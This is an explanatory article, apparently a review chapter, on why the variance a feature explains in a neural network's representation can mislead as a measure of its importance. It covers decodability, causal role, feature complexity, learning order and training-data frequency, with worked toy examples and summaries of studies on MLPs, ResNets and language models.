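# Confounds in measuring the importance of features in neural representations

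## What it means for a feature to be important in a representation

Neuroscientists record the activity of biological neurons, and machine-learning researchers record the activity of artificial ones, to work out what a system computes. They often look for the properties of the input that show up most clearly in the activity and treat those as the properties the system relies on. For example, if the activity of an image classifier varies mainly with the colour of the objects, the classifier looks like a colour detector.

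How clearly a property shows up in a representation can be a poor guide to how much the output depends on it. A property may show up clearly because it is easy to compute, because the network learned it early in training, or because it is common in the data. Another property that the output depends on just as much may leave only a weak trace. Ease of computation, order of learning and frequency are therefore potential confounds, which are factors other than a property's contribution to the output that change how important the property appears.

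### Activity, features and roles

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on one number, its activation. A layer of n units therefore turns every input into a list of n numbers, or equivalently a point in n-dimensional space. The firing rates of a few hundred recorded neurons form the same kind of list. The language model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and carries 4,096 numbers between them for each token (a word or piece of a word). In models of this type, called transformers, these numbers form a running total. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the activity at a given layer as the initial encoding of the input plus everything the components up to that point have added.

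An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces across a layer or a brain area. The pattern matters more than any single unit. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, experimenters could still read task variables from the population after leaving out the neurons that were individually selective for them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* as evidence against taking the single neuron as the natural unit of explanation.

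*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that can be written as a function of the input. Examples are the colour of an object in a picture and whether a sentence is plural. Many researchers instead use the word for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the resulting confusion as one between the content of a representation and its vehicle. Barez and colleagues use the word for the vehicle, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. That definition suits their purposes, but here it would settle in advance whether a feature is important, because nothing the network leaves unused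 could count as a feature. If a feature is a property of the input, it remains open whether the network represents it, how strongly, and for what purpose.

The computational role of a feature is what it contributes to the output once the network has computed its value. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a network with two separate outputs, one for whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and one for whether the sentence is grammatical. Grammaticality is far harder to compute, but once the network has both values, it only has to output each one, so the two features have equal computational roles.

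The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it follows and from the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Only the first and third matter here. A feature's role is part of what the system computes, and the amount of activity devoted to the feature is part of the physical implementation.

### Three meanings of "important"

Calling a feature important in a representation may mean that it is decodable, so that one can recover its value from the activity. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the activity. Decodability depends on the kind of decoder. Every feature is a function of the input, so a sufficiently powerful decoder can recover any feature from a layer that preserves the whole input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore separates the claim that some decoder does better with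 the activity than without it from the stronger claim that a stated class of decoders recovers the feature almost perfectly. The stated class is most often linear decoders, which compute a weighted sum of the activations and apply a threshold if the answer is yes or no.

"Important" may also refer to feature strength, meaning that the feature accounts for much of the variance in the activity, so the activity changes a lot when the feature changes. Or it may mean that the system's output depends on the feature, which researchers test by altering the activity and observing how the output changes.

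Being able to decode a feature from a representation does not show that behaviour depends on it. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. These networks process an image as patches, each with its own activations. In the final layer, probes could decode the count accurately from the patches showing objects, but swapping in activations from another run no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, even though probes could decode little information about the count there.

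Faint activity can also be important to a network's output. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network to continue a chaotic time series, then disabled its units in many combinations. They credited each unit with the average difference it made across those combinations (its Shapley value, a measure from game theory). One unit whose activity barely fluctuated made a considerable contribution to the output. This can happen because a signal's effect on the output depends on what later stages do to it, which a recording of the signal alone does not show. In one of their toy cases, thirty sine waves feed a unit that adds them and doubles the sum, so each wave contributes twice its own size.

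Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an experimenter establishes by changing the component and seeing the behaviour change, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts singing because it also upsets circuits downstream, but birds with a permanent lesion of the region recover. An intervention shows that something depends on the region, but determining what the region does takes more work.

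### Measuring feature strength

Strength has an exact definition. Lampinen and colleagues fit a linear regression that starts from the feature's value and predicts the activity of every unit. The strength of feature f is the share of the total variance that this regression explains:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f\, f(I) - \phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

I is an input, f(I) is the feature's value for that input, and φ(I) is the list of activations the input produces, minus the average activations over the dataset. W_f holds the regression weights, one per unit if the feature is a single number, chosen to bring the prediction W_f f(I) as close as possible to φ(I). ‖·‖² is squared length, the sum of squares over all units, and 𝔼 is the average over inputs. The denominator is the total variance, and the numerator is the variance that remains after predicting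 the activity from the feature. The measure is 1 when the feature completely determines the activity and 0 when knowing the feature does not help predict it.

The regression predicts the layer's activity from the feature, whereas a probe predicts the feature from the activity. A probe can succeed by using one small, reliable component of the activity, but the strength measure depends on how much of the layer's total activity the feature explains. A feature can therefore be perfectly decodable and still score close to zero.

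Lampinen and colleagues fit the weights on one set of inputs and score them on another, so the measure can be slightly negative when the regression fails to generalise. They also make their features statistically independent. If two features were correlated, the measure would count the same variance towards both.

### A running example

Take a layer whose activity is

$$x = 3e\cdot u + 1h\cdot v$$

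where e and h are two independent features, each equal to +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, and u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. The letters stand for "easy" and "hard". One can picture e as the value of a single input and h as the parity of four inputs, that is, whether an odd or even number of them are switched on. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on this reading.

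The layer has four possible states, which form the corners of a rectangle six units long in the direction u and two units wide in the direction v. The average activity is zero, and every state has squared length 3² + 1² = 10, so the total variance is 10. Regressing the activity on e gives the weights 3u, because e is independent of h. The residual is h·v, which has squared length 1, so the strength of e is 1 − 1/10 = 90%. Regressing on h leaves 3e·u, which has squared length 9, so the strength of h is 1 − 9/10 = 10%.

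A linear readout nevertheless recovers both features without error. The component of x along u is 3e and the component along v is h, so the sign of each component gives the value of its feature. Suppose the network must report e through one output and h through another, with equal credit for each. Erasing the component along u reduces accuracy on e to chance and leaves accuracy on h unchanged. Erasing the component along v does the reverse.

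| | e | h |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear readout | 100% | 100% |
| Variance | 9 | 1 |
| Feature strength | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the report after erasing the feature | 50% | 50% |

The directions u and v need not be individual units. In a layer of two units, the activations might be (3e + h)/√2 and (3e − h)/√2. Each unit then has a variance of 5, of which e supplies 4.5, so someone inspecting the units one at a time would also find that e accounts for 90% of each unit's variance.

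The imbalance disappears at the next step. To produce outputs of +1 and −1, the network multiplies the component along u by 1/3 and the component along v by 1. The outputs are then e and h, each with a variance of 1, so each feature explains half of the total variance.

A direction in a large model can distinguish true from false inputs while carrying little of the variance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple equations such as 37 + 15 = 52, half of them wrong, and trained linear probes to tell right from wrong. At layer 25, the probe's direction separated the two groups but carried only 1.01% of the variance, while a single direction perpendicular to it carried 32.56%. For statements about which country a city is in, the corresponding truth direction carried 17.01%. The 1.01% is not negligible, since it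 is about forty times what each of 4,096 directions would carry if the variance were spread evenly. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's answers, so it remains unclear how much its output depends on either direction.

### Variance as a proxy for importance

Many researchers rely on something close to the claim that variance and importance are the same, though few would defend it. In *Representation Biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a tacit "linking assumption" in neuroscience that the features explaining the most variance in neural activity matter most to the system's computation. They find that it underlies principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variance, and methods that compare two systems by the distances between their responses to the same inputs.

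Some methods adopt the assumption openly. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, want to catch medical classifiers that rely on shortcuts, such as a surgical marking beside a mole. They rescale every unit to the same spread and define the importance of a concept as the share of the layer's variance that it explains, giving any variance that correlated concepts have in common to the strongest of them. (In the two-unit layer above, the rescaling would change nothing, because both units already have the same variance.)

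Their results are reasonable evidence for the proxy. They trained ten skin-cancer classifiers on images with an artificial microscope rim added to between 0 and 90% of the melanomas. The rim's relative importance at the output rose from about zero to 43% as the classifiers relied on it more. In a brain-scan model meant to detect binge drinking, the method singled out the participants' sex. Retraining on data balanced for sex cut accuracy from 60.0% to 53.3%, where chance is 50%.

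But both of these readings come from the output layer, where variance in the activity is variance in the answer, so strength and dependence can hardly differ. Earlier layers behaved differently. The rim was also visible in the early layers of the classifier trained without it, which filtered it out later. The simulations in the same work offer limited support, since Rane and colleagues defined the true importance of a concept as the share of variance that changing it accounts for. Success in the simulations shows that the method estimates variance shares well, but not that those shares track the concept's effect on the output. Rane and colleagues themselves advise following up with targeted tests.

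Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Representation biases*, the preprint of the neuroscience article, that much of a layer's activity does not affect behaviour. If 256 units feed two outputs through a linear step, at least 254 independent directions cannot affect the outputs, and a method that gave every direction equal weight would mostly measure those.

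Variance can be a very poor proxy for importance in a real language model. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the highest-variance directions in the middle layers of GPT-2, a small 2019 model whose layers represent each token with 768 numbers. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing among, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145.

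Salfati proposes that importance is variance multiplied by sensitivity, or how much the output reacts to a change in a given direction. This fits the running example if sensitivity is the square of the readout weight, since e (9 × 1/9) and h (1 × 1) then have equal importance. The explanation is less convincing for GPT-2, though the perplexity figures don't depend on it. Salfati measured sensitivity with small random nudges and found it about the same in all 768 directions. Importance should then be as concentrated as variance, and eight directions should have been nearly enough. Small nudges probably don't test the same thing as removing directions entirely.

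### Why the roles must be equal by design

Measuring variance in an ordinary trained network cannot test the assumption that features explaining more variance are more important. If colour explains 90% of a layer's variance and texture 10%, colour may or may not matter nine times as much to what the network does. Testing the assumption requires a case where the features' importance is known independently of the variance they explain.

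Lampinen and colleagues build such cases. In the basic version, a network receives 32 binary inputs and must report two features, each through a separate output. The features depend on separate sets of inputs and are statistically independent, and the remaining inputs are noise. The final step for both features is a linear classification from the last hidden layer. Training continues until the network reports both features correctly on inputs it has not seen (in the wider set of experiments, accuracy is above 95% with a few stated exceptions, and often 100%). By construction, the two features contribute equally to the output. Any large and consistent difference in strength must therefore have another cause, such as how hard each feature is to compute. The gap between easy and hard features in these networks is about as wide as the gap between e and h.

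The design uses only one meaning of importance. If importance instead meant the amount of processing a feature requires, parity would rank above the value of a single input, and the variance shares would be even more misleading. The features' equal importance also depends on their being uncorrelated and reported through separate outputs. A person or a language model does not report each property of a sentence separately, and the properties of real sentences are correlated, so outside the laboratory there is usually no agreed measure of a feature's role to compare with the strength of its representation.

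## Feature complexity and the order of learning

### An easy and a hard feature in one network

A network can report an easy feature and a hard one equally well while the easy one accounts for about ten times as much of its activity. The basic experiment of Lampinen and colleagues, which produced this result, used a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit receives the activations of all the units in the layer before. The easy feature is the value of one input, A. The hard feature is the parity of four others:

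$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The hard feature is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even.

The network has four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, followed by one output for each feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained it on 4,096 examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, for up to 500,000 passes through the data. They started from ten different sets of random weights and averaged the results. (They give the number of inputs as 32 in the main text and 64 in the appendix. The appendix adds that they copied the easy feature onto four inputs, so that both features would involve the same number. The copying widens the gap slightly, but a single copy gives much the same result.)

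By the end of training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) reported that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, whose 64 activations go straight to the outputs, and the hard feature explained around 5%. Unlike the shares of e and h in the running example, these do not add up to 100%. Up to 45% of the variance is explained by neither feature, and part of it comes from the hard feature's inputs in another form.

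Before any training, a linear readout of the last hidden layer recovers the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy, because a random network preserves a good deal of information about its individual inputs. Training makes this accuracy perfect almost at once, while accuracy on the hard feature climbs much later. The easy feature's variance keeps growing long after its accuracy is perfect, especially while accuracy on the hard feature is rising fastest. Lampinen and colleagues divided every value by the total variance at the end of training, so the curve shows growth in the easy feature's variance itself and not only in its share.

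Some growth is unsurprising because the training objective, cross-entropy, penalises unconfident answers as well as wrong ones, so it keeps pushing the outputs further apart even after every answer is correct. That doesn't explain why the growth sped up while the network was learning the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues suggest some cooperative pressure between the two features but don't identify a mechanism.

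In one network that was tracked unit by unit, the units that ended up with the most variance explained by the hard feature had initially had the most explained by the easy feature. Their easy-feature variance rose as the network learned the hard feature, and signals about other inputs grew too. Training could explain this growth if it generally strengthened the weights into those units and so amplified whatever they carried, but the experiment did not test that. At the end of training, most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that encoded the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

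The hard feature was also concentrated in fewer units. Lampinen and colleagues measured this by rescaling every unit to the same variance, training a linear classifier to read out a feature, and scoring how unevenly the classifier's weights were spread over the units. A score of 0 means the weights are spread perfectly evenly, and higher scores mean they are spread less evenly. Harder features scored higher, even when the network had learned them first. The score describes the classifier's weights, which is not quite the same as counting the units that respond to the feature.

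Networks with four features behaved similarly. Lampinen and colleagues drew the features from five levels of difficulty and trained on 128 random combinations. Adding easy features lowered the variance of the harder ones, and adding hard features raised the variance of the easier ones. However, the networks learned the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were single inputs. In the other combinations, its low variance may partly reflect a failure to learn it, and the features no longer had equal roles.

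### Training the hard feature first

In the basic experiment, the hard feature is also the one the network learns last, so either property could be causing the gap in variance explained. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on one feature until it had mastered that feature, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since the network learns it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap, but the easy feature overtook the hard one soon after training on the easy one began, and it still explained more variance at the end.

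Learning order therefore accounts for part of the gap, but something about the hard feature keeps its variance low even when the network learns it first. Learning order probably also explains other effects, such as the stronger representation of features that are common in the training data, since a network trains on them more often and learns them earlier.

### Several encodings of the same feature

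A network can compute a nonlinear feature in more than one way. The smallest example is XOR ("exclusive or"), the parity of two inputs. One can compute it as "at least one is on, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". Each route passes through two intermediate values:

| X | Y | X or Y | not both | X without Y | Y without X | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
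| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A layer with two units can provide what the next layer needs to compute XOR in more than one way. If the units compute "X or Y" and "not both", the next layer gets XOR by adding them and subtracting 1. If they compute "X without Y" and "Y without X", it gets XOR by adding them. The first version has the same activity for the inputs 01 and 10 but distinguishes 00 from 11, while the second has the same activity for 00 and 11 but distinguishes 01 from 10. Because each version loses a distinction that the other keeps, no transformation, linear or nonlinear, can convert one into the other. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues point out that all the natural ways of representing a feature that copies a single input are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

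These by-products lower the feature's measured strength. If the four inputs are equally common, the total variance in either two-unit layer is 3/8, and XOR explains 1/8, or one third of the total. The other two thirds come from the extra distinction, which is between 00 and 11 in one layer and between 01 and 10 in the other. XOR would therefore have a measured strength of 33% in a layer that did nothing except prepare XOR.

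To find out how much variance the analysis was missing in this way, Lampinen and colleagues ran a broader regression that predicted the layer's activity from 16 indicators, one for each on/off pattern of the hard feature's four inputs. Each indicator equals 1 when its pattern occurs and 0 otherwise. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of these indicators, so the regression accounts for the parity and every by-product that depends only on those inputs. The easy feature doesn't need separate indicators because its value already captures everything about its input.

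When the network learned both features together, a large gap remained even on this broader measure. The gap vanished when the network learned the hard feature first, and with some hard features it even reversed slightly. The hard features tested ranged upward from a simple AND of several inputs. Eliminating the gap required both the broader measure and learning the hard feature first.

Extending the running example gives the same pattern. Suppose that computing h leaves a by-product in the layer that is independent of h and has twice the variance of h, as in the XOR layers. The variances are 9 for e, 1 for h and 2 for the by-product. Suppose also that training on h first would reduce the variance of e from 9 to 3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

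| | e | h alone | all patterns of h's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both learned together | 75% | 8% | 25% |
| h learned first | 50% | 17% | 50% |

The broader measure favors the hard feature because it counts all activity that depends on the four inputs, including leftover activity that the output never uses. In the untrained networks, which computed no parity, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did. So when the gap vanishes, the hard feature's inputs explain as much of the layer's variance as the easy feature does, but not all of that variance necessarily helps compute the parity.

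A network that computes XOR does something different from a network that copies an input, so one could object that the second cause is not a bias. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the differences in representation correspond to meaningful differences in computation. They are concerned that someone who finds that the parity itself explains about 5% of the variance may wrongly conclude that the network hardly uses it.

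### Learning order in deep linear networks

The link between early learning and strong representation is exact in deep linear networks, where each unit outputs just a weighted sum of its inputs. Two layers of weights in such a network can compute only what one layer could, but learning is still nonlinear because the layers multiply each other. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for this learning process, assuming uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights.

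Their solution breaks the task down into modes. A mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode links the distinction between animals and plants to properties such as being able to move. It is stronger than the modes for finer distinctions, such as the one between birds and fish. The amount a of a mode that the network has learned by time t is

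$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where a₀ is the small starting value and τ sets the time scale. The curve stays near zero for a while and then rises steeply to s. Coming within a small distance ε of s takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long. The two layers of weights contribute equally, √a each. The hidden layer's activity along the mode is therefore proportional to √a, and its variance is proportional to a. A network of this type learns the stronger modes sooner, and they end up with more variance.

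With strengths of 9 and 1, the variances in the hidden layer settle at 9 and 1, the same as for e and h. If ε is 0.01, the strong mode takes about 0.76τ to learn and the weak one about 4.6τ. But the strong mode's output is nine times as large as the weak one's, whereas in the running example the two outputs are equally large. If the target outputs are equally large and the inputs are uncorrelated, the modes have the same strength and the network learns them at the same time. So the theory connects early learning with strong representation, but in its simple form both result from a difference in the target outputs. Lampinen and colleagues designed their experiment to remove that difference.

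The theory also cannot cover parity. Switching W reverses the parity whatever the values of X, Y and Z, so the parity is odd just as often with W on as with W off. The same holds for the other three inputs, so no input is correlated with the parity. The parity's mode therefore has a strength of zero, and the weights for such a mode end at zero in the solution of Saxe and colleagues, so a linear network never learns parity. They found that a nonlinear network followed their curves closely on a task with a hierarchy of categories, but they warn that the match probably depends on the problem.

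A nonlinear network can learn the parity of four inputs, but only slowly, because knowing any three of them doesn't help in guessing the answer. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), a method that learns only from noisy averages over the data needs at least on the order of n^k averages to find which k of n inputs make up the parity, or about a million for four inputs out of 32. Gradient descent relies on similar averages. Other methods can find the inputs more easily. Far fewer examples, on the order of k log n, contain enough information to identify them, and if the data contain no errors, solving a set of linear equations finds them quickly.

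*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes how this kind of difficulty can leave a feature with smaller weights. In a one-layer network where a simple and a complex feature both predict the label, the corrections for the simple feature keep adding up while those for the complex feature fluctuate, so the simple feature's weights stay larger throughout. This case is closer to the parity experiment than the linear theory is, although the two features in that experiment had separate outputs instead of a shared label.

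### Simple and complex features in an ImageNet network

Networks trained on real images also tend to learn complex features later. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, trained a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, reaching 78.9% accuracy. They then extracted 10,000 features from the last layer before the output, about five for every unit, by learning a dictionary of directions from which they could rebuild the layer's activity. They call these dictionary elements "features", which fits the sense used here because each element's value is a function of the image.

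They measure complexity by asking how early in the network a linear probe can recover the feature:

$$K(z,x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_V\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big)$$

Here z is the feature's value for the image x, f_ℓ(x) is the activity at layer ℓ, and n is the number of layers. I_V (V-information) measures how much better a restricted class of decoders, in this case linear probes, can predict z when given the activity. Ordinary mutual information puts no limit on the decoder, so it would be the same for an image and an encrypted copy of it. K is low for a feature that is readable from the first layers onwards and high for one that emerges only in the last layers.

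The simplest features responded to colours such as those of sky and sea, to lines, to background blur and to watermarks. The most complex included ones for ears, whiskers and insect legs. To find out when the network learned each feature, Fel and colleagues ran linear probes on its last hidden layer after each of the 90 passes through the training data. More complex features tended to become readable later, with a correlation close to 0.5.

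Some of this moderate correlation may come from the method. Both scores average how well a linear probe recovers the same feature, one over layers and the other over time, so a feature that linear probes always recover poorly would score high on both. The complexity score also depends on the assumption that every layer makes features as easy to read linearly as it can, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge is clearly false early in training.

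They also measured each feature's importance as the average size of its value multiplied by its weight in the score for a class. This measures the feature's contribution to the output, not its variance. In the running example, e and h would be equally important by this measure, since 3 × 1/3 = 1 × 1. After the first pass through the data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, complex features tended to be less important. The average complexity of the features rose quickly and then levelled off, but it fell among the most important 1%, which means those features became readable at earlier and earlier layers.

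In this network, simple features are easier to compute and also contribute more to the answer. The result for parity, where the two roles were equal, therefore does not fully carry over to ordinary classifiers, where an easy feature may be strong partly because the network does depend on it more.

### What makes a feature simple

Researchers define simplicity in many ways. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several definitions, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, the size of the smallest model that can learn the feature, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and how well a linear probe can read it before training. Some researchers equate simple features with low spatial frequencies, meaning the broad, smooth variations in an image. Paren argues that all of these reflect the amount of information needed to describe the function,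 and so will usually agree. They agree in the parity experiment. One straight cut separates the classes when the feature is a single input, while four parallel cuts are enough for the parity of four inputs. Parity also takes a larger network, more updates and more examples to learn.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) describe features by their availability, meaning how easily a model can extract and use them, rather than defining simplicity. They distinguish availability from predictivity, the probability that a feature gives the right label. In their artificial data, two hidden values predict one label, and each value is embedded in a vector of 100 numbers. They make a value more available by multiplying its embedding by a larger factor, and less available by passing the embedding through a random nonlinear network that the model has to undo.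 Multiplying an embedding by a constant adds no information about the label, so an ideal classifier would ignore the scale.

When one feature was amplified 64 times, the trained networks relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even though it predicted the label correctly 85% of the time and the other feature did so 90% of the time. Purely linear networks had little or no such bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it. In photographs, the amplification could correspond to the area something covers. When Hermann and colleagues turned the two features into a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image classifier relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably.

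Availability is harder to separate from predictivity in ordinary data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of availability in a trained network, but the measure increased with the feature's correlation with the correct label. In a set of bird photographs with several shortcuts, the measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another. Both results suggest that the measure partly reflects how useful the feature is for the task.

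### When networks switch to complex features

If several features predict the same label, a network may not learn the complex ones at all. In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), each feature was enough on its own for perfect classification. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others made no difference. A feature can therefore be missing from a representation because a simpler one made it unnecessary. This could not happen in the parity experiment, because each feature had its own output.

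Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for when a network will move to a more complex feature. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels, which consists of a description of the model and a list of corrections for whatever the model fails to predict. With N training examples, the length of the description, leaving out randomness that no model could predict, is

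$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. A model based on a simple feature has a small L and a large D. If this model takes 100 bits to describe, and a more complex model takes 1,000 but saves 0.3 bits per example, the complex model becomes worthwhile at (1,000 − 100)/0.3 = 3,000 examples.

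Marty and colleagues tested the rule by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as above or below 5. A network could predict the label from the digit's shape, its colour, or a watermark that it would have to memorise. For each kind of feature, they estimated how complex the model would be and calculated the number of examples at which a network should switch. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes to find where the switch occurred. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. However, the networks switched gradually, while the rule predicts a sudden change.

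The model's description length in these tests is itself a measure of how easily a network learns. Marty and colleagues estimate it by adding up the extra errors a network makes before it has seen enough examples to converge. It would therefore be circular to cite simplicity in this sense to explain why a network needs few examples to learn a feature. The prediction about switching isn't circular, because they measure the description length for each feature separately, on data where only that feature is informative. The theory also covers only which features a network uses, not how much variance each receives.

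More data does not always help a network learn complex features. Paren trained networks on parities in which about half of the d relevant inputs counted towards the answer, and the network had to learn which ones. A multilayer perceptron could reliably learn the parity up to d = 16 with 8,000 examples and up to d = 22 with 80,000. A transformer also learned d = 16 with 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse when the number of training steps stayed the same. At d = 18, its accuracy on new inputs was 76% with 8,000 examples and 50%, or chance, with 80,000. When the number of steps increased in proportion to the data, it reached 100% with 80,000 examples.

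The two networks differed in size and training settings as well as architecture, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference was responsible. But whether the same transformer learned a given parity depended on how long Paren trained it. A feature's complexity is therefore not enough to predict whether a network will have learned it, or how early.

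## Feature frequency, output position, number of answers and architecture

Two features that are equally hard to compute can still explain different amounts of variance in a network's representations. Lampinen and colleagues found that this variance can depend on how often a feature occurs, when the network reports it, how much of the input it depends on and how many answers it allows. The size of these effects, and sometimes their direction, changes with the layer, the architecture and the training method.

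### Frequency in the training data

To test the effect of frequency, Lampinen and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons to report four features at once. Two were single inputs and two were parities. One feature of each kind equaled 1 in half of the examples, and the other in only 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but each rare feature explained less variance in the last hidden layer than the common feature of the same kind, averaged over 32 sets of starting weights.

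Lampinen and colleagues attribute the gap to learning order. Every example is labeled for the rare feature too, but a network that always predicts "absent" is right 90% of the time, so only a few of the examples train it to detect the feature.

Part of the gap comes from how explained variance depends on a feature's frequency, not from learning. A feature that is present in a share p of the inputs and shifts the activity by a distance d when present explains a variance of p(1 − p)d². That is 0.25d² for a feature present in half of the inputs and 0.09d² for one present in 10%. Lampinen and colleagues drew their test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the rare feature would have explained only about a third as much variance even if the network had represented both features identically.

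The running example shows how large this effect can be. Every row below uses the same network, with the same four states and perfect readout, but a different mix of inputs.

| Inputs used for the measurement | Strength of e | Strength of h |
|---|---|---|
| e and h each +1 in half of the inputs | 90% | 10% |
| h is +1 in only 10% | 96% | 4% |
| e is +1 in only 10% | 76% | 24% |

Measuring strength on inputs where every feature is present half the time would remove this part of the effect, and any remaining gap would come from training. The experiment doesn't separate the two, so it shows that frequency changes a feature's measured strength but not how much of the change is in the network itself.

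### Frequency in larger language models

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 tests whether frequency makes one feature stronger than another in a larger language model that has learned both equally well. When Lampinen and colleagues restated their findings in 2025, the only evidence they cited from larger models was the ImageNet study by Fel and colleagues. A few newer studies come close to the question, but none answers it.

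Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as a country and its largest city, in three open models with one to seven billion parameters. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map from the model's activity for the subject (France) to its activity for the object (Paris). They scored the map by how often using it to edit the subject's activity made the model give a different subject's object.

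The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. The score was consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held even early in training.

However, the score measures whether one linear map fits a whole relation, not the share of variance the relation explains. The models were also generally more accurate on relations with high scores, so frequency may have affected both how well the models learned the facts and how they represented them. The relation between a star and its constellation comes closest to separating these two effects. OLMo-7B answered 84% of these questions correctly when given five examples in the prompt, but the linear map scored only 44%, and the pairs had appeared together only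 about 21 times on average. Only one other relation, also rare, had a similarly large gap.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) controlled frequency directly in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks: comparing arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and adding them in modular arithmetic. They varied the frequency from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one example every ten batches. In a model with one billion parameters, more frequent examples led to better representation of the features the tasks require.

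But the presence of these features was closely associated with accuracy on new examples, so this mostly compares models that had learned a task with models that hadn't. For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues also looked for the feature only within the 50 directions of greatest variance, so a model that represented it with less variance could have scored low while still using it.

They also derived a rule for which features a network keeps when it has too few units for all of them. In their simplified setting, a linear network learns a mixture of regression tasks, and each feature has a utility of

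$$u = \pi\lambda$$

where π is the share of examples that come from the feature's task and λ is the variance the feature contributes to that task's target. A network with N hidden units keeps the N features with the highest utility. A feature from a task that makes up 10% of the data therefore needs five times the λ of a feature from a task that makes up 50% to have the same priority. This explains why a small network may never learn a rare feature. It doesn't explain why a rare feature stays faint after the network has learned it, because in this setting every feature that the network keeps has the same variance in the hidden layer.

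The spacing of examples matters as well as their number. Huang and colleagues kept the total fixed but inserted the examples in bursts, with gaps of up to 100 batches. Longer gaps led to higher loss on the task. In their account, training on other text between bursts overwrites part of what a model has learned, and smaller models lose more of it.

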